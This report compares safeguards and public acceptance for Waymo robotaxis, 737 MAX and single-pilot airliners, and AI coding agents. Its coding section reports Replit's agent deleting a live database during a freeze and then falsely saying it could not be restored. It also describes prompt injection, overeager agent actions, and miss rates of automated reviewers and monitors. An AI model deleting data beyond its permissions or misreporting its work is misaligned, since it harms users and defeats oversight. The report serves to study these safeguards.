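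The figures for human drivers exclude freeways. The comparison also counts only collisions, so it misses incidents in which a car blocks a junction, passes a stopped school bus or drives past construction workers without hitting anyone. Many of Waymo's troubles with regulators have involved incidents like these. Residents may also notice the number of crashes more than the rate. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the Los Angeles Times found that the rate per million miles was falling.

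### Recalls and the freeway ban

A robotaxi recall usually means new software or tighter limits rather than a visit to a repair shop. The table lists Waymo's recalls since May 2025.

| Date | Vehicles | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Newer software |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Cars could set off again before a school bus turned off its flashing lights | New software |
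| May 2026 | More than 3,000 | Cars could slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping | Tighter limits on weather and routes at first |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars could enter closed freeway construction zones | Freeway limits, then new software |
| November 2026 | About 4,500 | Cars could enter and stay in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until Waymo finds a remedy |
| November 2026 | Not reported | Cars could respond poorly to police directing traffic by hand | New software |

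Cars that run the same software have the same software defects, so a recall can cover an entire fleet. Shared software also lets Waymo update every car within days, though the update may not fix the defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that all the affected cars had received the update for school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed, because most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

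Waymo restricted its operational design domain as an emergency measure in response to problems with floods and freeways. After the flooding defect, it changed its weather controls and maps to keep cars away from flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo could make these changes before the cars could handle deep water.

The same approach did not work as well on freeways, where Waymo began service in 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo withdrew from freeways and issued the June recall. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported its return on 29 July.

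The problem came back in the autumn. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October. Three of them did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo had narrowed its operating domain to reduce exposure to closures. The DMV dates an incident with three cars near Burlingame to 5 November, so either there were two similar incidents or one of the dates is wrong. Separately, on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

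On 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from all California freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways in other states too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the DMV, the latest construction zone incidents happened despite an earlier restriction. A complete freeway ban is easy to enforce because freeways are always on the map. To avoid only closed lanes, the car must recognise the closure or someone must report it, and poor recognition of closures was the original problem.

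Unlike Cruise, Waymo kept its permission to drive on other streets, where it provided more than half a million trips a week. The DMV had adopted rules in April 2026 that let it restrict part of a driverless service. Such rules make it easier for a regulator to act early, since it can stop the dangerous part of a service without closing the rest. They also make the two companies' treatment harder to compare, because the DMV had fewer options in 2023.

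No one was hurt in the freeway incidents and, according to Waymo, no car hit anything. The DMV still called the cars an "imminent hazard". Its decision shows that a regulator's acceptance can fall even while crash figures remain good.

### Who rides and who objects

Americans who have ridden in a robotaxi generally like it. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports a national survey by Cox Automotive, a car-industry services company. In the survey, 83% of riders said their view of automated vehicles had improved after a ride. Of those who had never ridden in one, 61% were uncomfortable with driverless cars, and 64% wanted them to be significantly safer than human drivers.

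These figures cannot show how much a ride changes people's minds, because the most nervous people are unlikely to book one and the riders were recalling their earlier opinions. About one in five Cox respondents said they had ridden in a robotaxi, which looks high. Between February and May 2026, the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo has more than 1,000 cars. Only 5% had recently used a driverless taxi, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Different time periods may explain part of the gap, but the Cox sample may also include unusually keen users.

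Most people in Los Angeles County also doubted that the cars were safe, so living among robotaxis is not enough to convince most people they are safe. Residents see cars stuck at junctions as well as the thousands that pass without trouble, and local news mainly covers the stuck cars.

Liaison Strategies, a polling firm, surveyed Toronto residents when Waymo had only begun mapping and testing there. HeadTopics' *Poll* reports that 64% supported tests with a human driver in the car, while 36% supported paid rides without one. The safety driver probably explains much of this difference, but people may also object less to a test than to a commercial service.

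| What should happen next in Toronto | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| More tests with a driver and no driverless rides for the public | 35% |
| Driverless rides in selected areas | 30% |
| An end to testing | 18% |
| A permanent paid service | 11% |

The option that limited driverless rides to selected areas was also a trial. It looks much more popular than a permanent service, but the poll doesn't show whether people liked the area limit or the chance to stop. Adding the second and fourth rows gives 41% who would allow some driverless rides, only five points above the 36% who supported paid rides in general.

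A discount persuaded some people to choose a Waymo. If both cars cost $20 and arrived at the same time, 71% would take the one with a driver and 15% would take the Waymo. If the Waymo cost $5 less, 27% would take it and nearly 60% would take the car with a driver. In San Antonio, Waymo took longer than Uber and offered no such discount, so it had to attract passengers who enjoyed the ride itself. One man there told reporters that his son liked Waymo because he did not have to talk to a driver.

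YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026, while more of them considered using it. News about floods and construction zones may have damaged its reputation even as new services made it a practical choice in more cities.

Ride numbers show growing use. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. It was the company's busiest month there, four months after the incidents in May. Ride counts are an imperfect measure of public acceptance, because a few enthusiasts can take many of the rides and the total depends on how many cars Waymo supplies. Miles driven would be an even worse measure, because almost half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger.

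### Whether experience or design matters more

None of these surveys randomly varied whether a robotaxi had a safety driver, remote staff or a limited service area. A conjoint experiment could vary all three, along with price and journey time. Researchers could also tell some respondents how many cars each remote adviser supports, which passengers normally cannot know.

Uber's service in Las Vegas could also be used to test the effect of a safety driver. From March 2026, Uber could match customers with a robotaxi from Hyundai-backed Motional, with a person behind the wheel. On 2 December the companies announced that some cars would have nobody behind the wheel. Customers can still choose a human driver, and the robotaxi costs nothing extra. If Uber assigned the two versions at random and recorded how many people refused each one, it could directly measure how much the safety driver affects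 acceptance. Comparing refusals before and after December would be weaker evidence, because the service area and publicity may have changed too.

For now, experience seems to be a better explanation than design for who chooses to ride, though part of the difference between riders and others is surely self-selection. Design seems more important for whether people allow robotaxis on their streets. Toronto's residents were much more comfortable with a driver in the car, and California's regulators withdrew permission to drive on freeways but not on city streets. Backup brakes and computers may prevent crashes without affecting either decision much, because few passengers or pedestrians know they exist.

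Service areas are still expanding. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, after tens of thousands of people had signed up, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Motional's driverless cars serve only downtown Las Vegas, fixed pick-up points on the Strip and some busy shopping and entertainment areas, but the company plans to expand.

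Waymo's speed limits have tightened since November, and its cars now stay off freeways everywhere in the United States. Tesla may let its customers' cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but at first only inside its robotaxi zones and as part of a network Tesla controls.

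## Airliners: two pilots, two sensors and proposals for fewer

An airliner in trouble has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, whereas a robotaxi can usually stop. Manufacturers therefore duplicate an airliner's critical sensors and computers, and regulators require a second pilot. European rules require two pilots on every airline jet and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

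According to ATI's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), five people commonly worked on an airliner's flight deck 50 years earlier. Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* lists them as a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Equipment and the two pilots gradually took over the work of the other three. Going from two pilots to one would be a bigger step, because it would remove the only other person in the cockpit who can notice a pilot's mistake.

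On a normal flight, one pilot flies and the other monitors, and they share the navigation and radio work. The autopilot does most of the flying during the cruise, so both pilots mostly supervise it and each other. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) calls this cross-checking one of the cornerstones of flying with a crew. It catches slips and poor decisions, and pilots also learn to watch each other for signs of illness.

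The two pilots are only partly independent checks. They have similar training, work the same hours and hear the same alarms, so one fault can confuse both. This happened in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### How one sensor led to two crashes

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as flying slowly enough to approach a stall, the engines made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), Boeing met the rules by adding a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

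MCAS works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up. It activates when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is too high. The aircraft has a sensor for this on each side of the fuselage, but the original MCAS relied on only one of them. A false reading could set off the following cycle:

1. The sensor wrongly indicated a high angle of attack.
2. MCAS tilted the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
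3. A pilot pressed a switch on the control wheel to tilt it back. Releasing the switch reset MCAS.
4. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

There was a limit on the size of each command but not on the number of commands. If the pilots reversed only part of each command, the tilt built up until pulling back on the control column could no longer raise the nose.

The pilots were the remaining safeguard, because they could disable the motor that moved the stabiliser with two cut-out switches. One Lion Air crew used the switches when MCAS misfired, and landed at their planned destination. The same fault recurred on the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October 2018. That flight, Lion Air Flight 610, crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board.

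Two earlier checks had also failed. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor without noticing. A proper test at installation would have revealed the error, but investigators could not establish that mechanics had done one.

The FAA concluded from the successful flight that an average crew could identify the problem and handle it using existing procedures. On 7 November, it ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software. One safe landing and one crash were weak evidence for relying on pilots. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after MCAS again acted on a false reading, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

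Flight data from both accidents showed that the crews could not manage the moving stabiliser while also dealing with the sensor failure's other effects in the cockpit. The false reading created the danger and made it harder for the pilots to diagnose. An alert that the two sensors disagreed might have helped them. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

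### What changed before the aircraft returned

The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on its review of the aircraft. The table lists the main changes that it required.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | The software compares both sensors and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | It can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high |
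| Repeated commands could overpower the pilots | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone |
| A computer fault could also move the stabiliser | A monitor compares the two flight computers and shuts down false commands |
| The disagreement alert depended on an optional display | The alert works on every aircraft |
| Crews struggled to recognise the fault | Eight new or revised procedures, and special training before pilots fly the aircraft |
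| A miscalibrated sensor passed through repair | An independent check after repairs, and a test of both sensors on every aircraft before its return |

When the two sensors disagree, the software cannot determine which one is wrong, so it turns MCAS off. This is acceptable because pilots do not need MCAS to fly the plane, as Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out. If they did, the aircraft would need a third source of information to settle the disagreement.

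Comparing the two sensors would not help if both were wrong by the same amount. The limits on MCAS would still work, because a false activation could happen only once and would leave the pilots in control. Leeham News argues that very little in MCAS had to change to make a false activation harmless, and describes the second sensor as an additional protection. Boeing could have prevented much of the danger by limiting what MCAS could do, even without better error detection.

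The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Pilots still have the cut-out switches, and their training has improved.

The FAA lifted its ban on 18 November 2020, and other countries made their own decisions. Because the FAA had approved the original design, its approval alone might not have persuaded them. It had therefore brought in technical experts who had not worked on the original approval, and regulators and airline pilots from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union had taken part in tests of the new design and training.

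Passengers had much less influence. They could refuse to board, but bookings are a poor measure of how many wanted to. People mostly choose a flight by its route, time and price, and an airline can change the aircraft after they have paid. A full 737 MAX might mean that passengers trusted the new software or that they never checked which aircraft they were on. A poll that names the aircraft reminds people of the crashes, which they might not think about when booking. Neither bookings nor a general poll would show whether the second sensor itself reassured anyone.

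### Why manufacturers and airlines want fewer pilots

While Boeing was adding a check to the 737 MAX, other manufacturers were looking for ways to do without the check that a second pilot provides. In 2017, Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to examine whether airliners could fly with fewer pilots. One of the two main proposals, extended minimum-crew operations, would keep two pilots for take-off and landing but let one sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. The other, single-pilot operations, would have one pilot for the whole flight.

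The first proposal is mainly for long flights, which now need extra pilots so that crew members can rest. Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*, relaying a Politico report, puts the total at four pilots. Airlines would need fewer if two pilots could take turns to sleep. Airbus worked on the idea with Cathay Pacific in Project Connect, which aimed to introduce it by 2025.

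Manufacturers argue that the autopilot and other systems already do enough for one pilot to manage the cruise, when little usually happens. They propose adding equipment to detect an incapacitated pilot and keep the aircraft stable until the other pilot takes over. Supporters also point to a shortage of pilots and the money airlines could save.

That saving would be useful to airlines but hard for passengers to notice. *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (Stewart and Harris, 2019) reports that crews account for at most 13% of operating costs excluding fuel and propulsion. Pilots make up about two-thirds of crew costs on an airliner with two pilots and three cabin crew. Halving the number of pilots would therefore save no more than about 4% of those operating costs, before the cost of new equipment or ground support staff. Airlines made only $7.54 in profit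 per passenger in 2017, so even a small saving could matter a great deal.

### What the European study found

EASA commissioned a study from research centres in the Netherlands and Germany on whether flying with one pilot in the cockpit would be as safe as flying with two. Rutten and colleagues first described how two pilots handle each part of a flight, then examined what would change if one were asleep. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

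Under the manufacturers' proposal, the resting pilot would be away for 120 to 150 minutes. The autopilot would have to be on, with no relevant faults and no bad weather expected. If the work became too much for one person, the pilot flying would wake the other, who could help only after a delay.

This delay could be long because people think less clearly just after waking. Earlier research suggests that this sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, but some emergencies require action much sooner. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a person would typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

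Staying awake would also be difficult for the pilot flying. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In an older study of simulated subtle incapacitation, detecting the pilot's condition took 1.5 minutes on average. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. If cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would wait an average of seven and a half minutes for the next visit.

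In the A350 experiment, one pilot handling a medical emergency alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, with no second pilot to cross-check the choice. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they went through the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, such as whether a pilot has followed the steps for a failed engine. Rutten and colleagues conclude that current technology could not check every decision, and a person checking their own work may repeat the same error.

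Some results were more favourable to the proposal. Pilots flying alone in the A320 experiment rated their workload as comfortable or lower, and crews dealt with an engine fire about as well after an interrupted rest as otherwise. But few crews took part. The resting pilot was also already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test the hardest case, in which the fire itself wakes the resting pilot.

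Today's flights do not always have two alert pilots either. European rules allow one pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover. The proposal would make such periods about three times as long and part of the normal plan for a flight.

EASA concluded in June 2025 that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It named five main problems: incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checks and physical needs such as going to the toilet. This conclusion does not show that the proposal is dangerous or how many more accidents it would cause. EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the safeguard. The researchers could not judge how well some of the planned systems would work because the manufacturers had not given them the details.

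### The pilots' case and the position in late 2026

Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. In Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*, the German union Vereinigung Cockpit argues that a lone pilot has far more to do in a crisis and that no system can yet replace an incapacitated one. It also rejects moving the second pilot to a ground control station, because the data link could be delayed or hit by a cyberattack. Waymo's remote support had a similar weakness during the San Francisco power cut.

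Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but some of the unions' concerns have support elsewhere. *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), a commentary in a medical journal, also warns that sensors for detecting incapacitation are missing or unreliable. It adds that data from today's long flights, which carry extra pilots, cannot be used to predict how boredom and interrupted sleep would affect a pilot flying alone.

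New figures on fatigue partly support both sides. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports a survey of 7,200 pilots published by the European Cockpit Association, a federation of pilots' unions. Of these, 76.8% said they had briefly fallen asleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, and the survey covered the busy summer season. If the figure is roughly right, leaving one pilot alone looks risky, but two exhausted pilots are also a weaker safeguard than they appear. Supporters of the proposal claim that planned sleep would reduce fatigue, but Vereinigung Cockpit replies that nobody has shown this.

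EASA had become more cautious before the study ended. According to Digi24, EASA planned in 2023 to write rules for introducing flights with one pilot at the controls during the cruise, but by January 2025 it had decided to concentrate on new cockpit technology first. It now plans to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the pilots' alertness, and to use it with two pilots. Like the breast screening programmes that add AI as a third reader, this approach adds a machine check without removing a person. EASA would consider smaller crews only after the technology had proved beneficial in ordinary flights.

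That was still the position in late 2026, and the two-pilot requirement remained in force. The European Cockpit Association was not fully reassured, because EASA had left the idea open for the longer term. Research also continues, and CORDIS, the EU's research database, describes a project on automated assistance for smaller crews and for aircraft whose only pilot is incapacitated.

### What passengers say they would accept

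Passengers know about an airliner's second pilot but not about most of its other safeguards. In Stewart and Harris's online survey of 117 people in the UK, 94% knew that airliners have two pilots. People would therefore be much more likely to notice the removal of a pilot than the removal of a second radiologist.

The next table compares several surveys. Stewart and Harris cite the first two, by MacSween-George and by Vance and Malik. *Would You Fly On A Plane With Only One Pilot?* (Petersen, 2023) reports the Australian poll, which a pilots' association released.

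| Survey | Who flies the plane | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| MacSween-George, 2003 | No pilot on board | 10.5% would fly |
| Vance and Malik, 2015 | No pilot on board | 34.8% would be more likely than not to fly |
| Stewart and Harris, 2019 | One pilot, short flight | 45.9% would fly and 5.5% might |
| Australian poll, 2023 | One pilot | 89% would feel less safe |
| YouGov, 2026 | AI without human review | 65% definitely would not allow it |

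The increase between the first two rows may reflect growing acceptance, but it could also come from differences in the people surveyed and the questions used. The third and fourth rows are compatible, because someone can feel less safe with one pilot and still take the flight, especially if it is short or cheap.

Stewart and Harris's result is uncertain because they surveyed whoever chose to respond, and only 109 people gave complete enough answers for the main analysis. Before the survey, they held focus groups with 18 people. Nine would fly with one pilot, six would not and three were unsure. Participants worried about heart attacks, tiredness and computer failures. Some were more comfortable with the idea if someone on the ground could take control, but others feared hackers or a lost connection.

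Every focus group mentioned the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the airliner into a mountain. The crash supports the participants' fear of leaving one person in control, but it also shows that a backup has to be able to reach the controls.

The survey also asked whether people would fly with one pilot if the ticket were 20% or 50% cheaper, and their answers helped to predict who was willing to fly. But a saving of about 4% on part of an airline's costs could not pay for either discount. Passengers on a single-pilot flight would probably save a few dollars, or nothing if the airline kept the money.

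Studies by Rice, Winter and colleagues in 2015 found that passengers preferred two pilots, followed by one pilot with support from the ground, then no pilot. This ranking fits the medical experiments, but it doesn't show whether passengers value a second pilot as a check on errors, a replacement in case of illness or company for the first.

In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 US adult citizens what they would let AI do without any human review or oversight. Sixty-five percent definitely would not let it fly their passenger plane, compared with 57% who definitely would not let it drive them and their family on the highway. The question excluded remote supervisors as well as pilots, a much more radical change than letting one pilot sleep during the cruise. The result is therefore evidence of public opposition to removing people altogether, but weak evidence of how many passengers would accept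 one pilot assisted by AI.

Airlines might start with cargo. In the 2003 survey, 50.5% of people accepted aircraft without pilots for cargo, nearly five times the share who would fly on one themselves. Vance and Malik found that passengers expected to see these cargo aircraft operate safely for a long time before flying on one themselves. A Boeing research executive quoted in *Single-pilot airline operations* also expected cargo flights to come first, and thought passengers would not be ready to fly with one pilot for a "couple of decades". Cargo flights would put fewer people on board at risk, but they often have no cabin crew to check on the pilot, and people on the ground would have no say in whether to accept the risk.

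## Coding agents: from asking permission to restricted environments

Software companies have already removed many of the human approvals that their coding agents used to require, while airliners still need two pilots. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are AI agents that write and change software. Many of their users can turn off a safeguard within seconds, and the companies can count how often they do. Coding therefore provides unusually direct evidence of what users accept in practice, although most of it comes from companies that sell the agents.

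### How a coding agent works

In a coding agent, an ordinary program connects a language model to a set of tools. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in a shop's checkout page:

1. The model requests a search of the project's files for the code that runs the checkout.
2. The program carries out the search and gives the model the result.
3. The model requests a change to one file, then a command that runs the shop's tests.
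4. If a test fails, the model receives the error message and tries something else, until the tests pass or it needs an answer from the developer.

Commands carry most of the risk, because they can do almost anything the developer could do from the same computer, such as deleting files or changing a live website. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may go further than the user wanted, for example by deleting something that was in the way. It may misjudge what an action will affect. It may follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file, an attack known as prompt injection. It may also pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice.

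The program can check each request before carrying it out, and other safeguards apply before or after that point.

| Safeguard | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The user approves an action before it runs | People stop reading the prompts |
| Allowed-command list | Chosen commands run without a prompt | Users add entries that are too broad |
| Sandbox | The computer restricts which files and servers the agent can reach | Some tasks need access to more |
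| Automated review | A second model blocks risky actions | It misses some of them |
| Version control | The project keeps earlier versions of its files | It cannot undo changes made elsewhere |
| Human code review | Another developer reads the new code before the team adopts it | The agent's commands have already run |

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing what they want. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

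Developers usually keep the live, or production, database separate from the one they use for development. Replit's agent was working in development but could reach both. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The freeze did not help because nothing enforced it, just as a £50 cap on an invoice agent would not help if the bank did not enforce it.

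The agent then told Lemkin that rolling the project back to an earlier state would not restore the data. This was wrong, and he recovered the data himself. When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked, but a language model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of its cause.

| What went wrong | Replit's response |
|---|---|
| An agent in development could reach the production database | Automatic separation of the two databases |
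| The freeze was only an instruction | A planning mode in which the agent can discuss the project without changing it |
| The agent gave false information about recovery | Improvements to the rollback system |

Separating the databases would have prevented this deletion no matter what the agent did. The planning mode protects only people who choose it. Masad said that Replit already had backups and a one-click restore, according to The Stack. A rollback can restore deleted records, but it can't retrieve customer data that an agent has sent to a stranger.

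During the incident, Lemkin asked how anyone could use such a tool for a real product. He later told Fortune that Replit's changes were "good, important steps on a journey", but that vibe-coded apps, which people build by talking to an AI, were not yet ready for many commercial uses. He also said he would now challenge an agent's claim that data was gone. This is only one case, and NDTV reported that Replit had also promised him a refund, but his reaction suggests that a user can stay interested in a tool after a serious failure if the company then restricts what the agent can access.

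### Why people stop reading permission prompts

A permission prompt might have saved Lemkin's database if he had read it. Claude Code originally asked for permission before most commands and file changes, and users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, since most commands are safe. An OpenAI automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they do read some things carefully. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, rather than because they think it is dangerous.

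Better evidence comes from a study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured, and approving the command did no damage. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

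Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even early on, about five in six testers approved the command. Some may not have understood it, and others may have been used to clicking "approve" in their normal work. The testers were also not working on their own projects. Developers who could lose a real database might look more closely, unless they were rushing to meet a deadline.

Outside the study, many developers avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. If the testers' 13.6% detection rate applied to the other three-quarters of sessions, prompts would stop about 10% of dangerous commands overall.

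OpenAI's staff behaved similarly. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that some employees wrote overly permissive rules, some users switched to a mode without restrictions and others approved commands they did not fully understand. They argue that the friction of frequent approvals harms security. A strict safeguard can thus leave people less safe than a milder one if it annoys them enough to turn off all safeguards.

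### Limiting what the agent can reach

Companies can reduce permission prompts by deciding in advance where an agent may act freely. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that lets Claude Code change files only in the current project folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both limits on the agent and any program it starts. The user sees a prompt only when the agent tries to go outside these limits.

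In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. A session that would have had 100 prompts would have 16, well below the 50 after which the testers caught almost nothing. The user might therefore read each one somewhat more carefully, but the greater benefit is that the limits still work when the user is completely inattentive.

The limits on files and network access depend on each other. An agent that could read a password but not connect to unknown servers could not easily leak it. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's own computers, the company also keeps the user's login details outside the sandbox. A separate program adds them to a request only after checking, for example, that the agent is sending code to the right place. Replit's databases lacked this kind of separation.

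Codex runs in a sandbox by default. It can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't access the network without approval. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.

OpenAI restricts its own employees more tightly. According to OpenAI (2026), administrators set requirements that users cannot override, such as running Codex in a sandbox. The agent can reach expected websites, needs approval for unfamiliar ones and cannot reach some at all. Logs record the user's requests, the agent's actions and each approval, so that after an alert security staff can work out what happened.

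Sandboxes also have drawbacks. Anthropic describes them as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. An agent cannot update a live website from inside a sandbox that blocks access to it, and every exception to such a block is a possible route for harm. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted connections led Anthropic to revise its designs. The 2026 security incidents at AI developers tested containment much more severely than everyday coding does.

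### A second model as the reviewer

Both companies now use another model to review many of the actions that used to require a person's approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, edits within the project and tools that only read files need no review. A Claude model checks most other actions in two stages. The first stage is quick and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines it more carefully and can still allow it.

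The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the reviewer to a bad decision. Hiding the AI's results from radiologists serves a similar purpose in breast screening.

Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, is narrower because it considers only requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

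If the reviewer refuses, the agent must find a safer approach or ask the user. In the example of 10,000 actions, the reviewer considered the 720 that would have left the sandbox and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of these cases and stopped to ask in three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Read-only tools and edits within the project | Actions inside the sandbox |
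| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks or leaks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

These figures cannot show which reviewer is better, because each company wrote its own tests. Anthropic's 17% also comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases were actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged later, so the test leaves out any that nobody noticed.

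In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. A more cautious reviewer would miss fewer overeager actions but interrupt the user more often. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, about 20 times as many as the two stages together.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, many more than people did. Anthropic's figures can also be used to compare which commands auto mode and people caught.

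| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring the testers' approval as well as auto mode's would have caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (5%). If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. Some of the same commands were apparently hard for both people and the model to judge, so adding a human prompt after the automated check would help even less than the testers' poor overall record suggests.

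Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the figures exclude sessions that were never flagged.

Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

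| | Without the safeguards | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Codex's safeguards prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test is therefore better evidence of a difference between the models than between the reviewers. The test also left out the protections in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

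Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Miss rates depend heavily on which cases testers choose, and these were harder than ordinary work, so the 81% figure does not apply there.

Neither company claims that its reviewer is reliable enough to work alone. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review and that it is not designed to catch a model that is hiding its intentions. Anthropic still recommended isolated environments when it launched auto mode, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

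### Undoing and reviewing the agent's work

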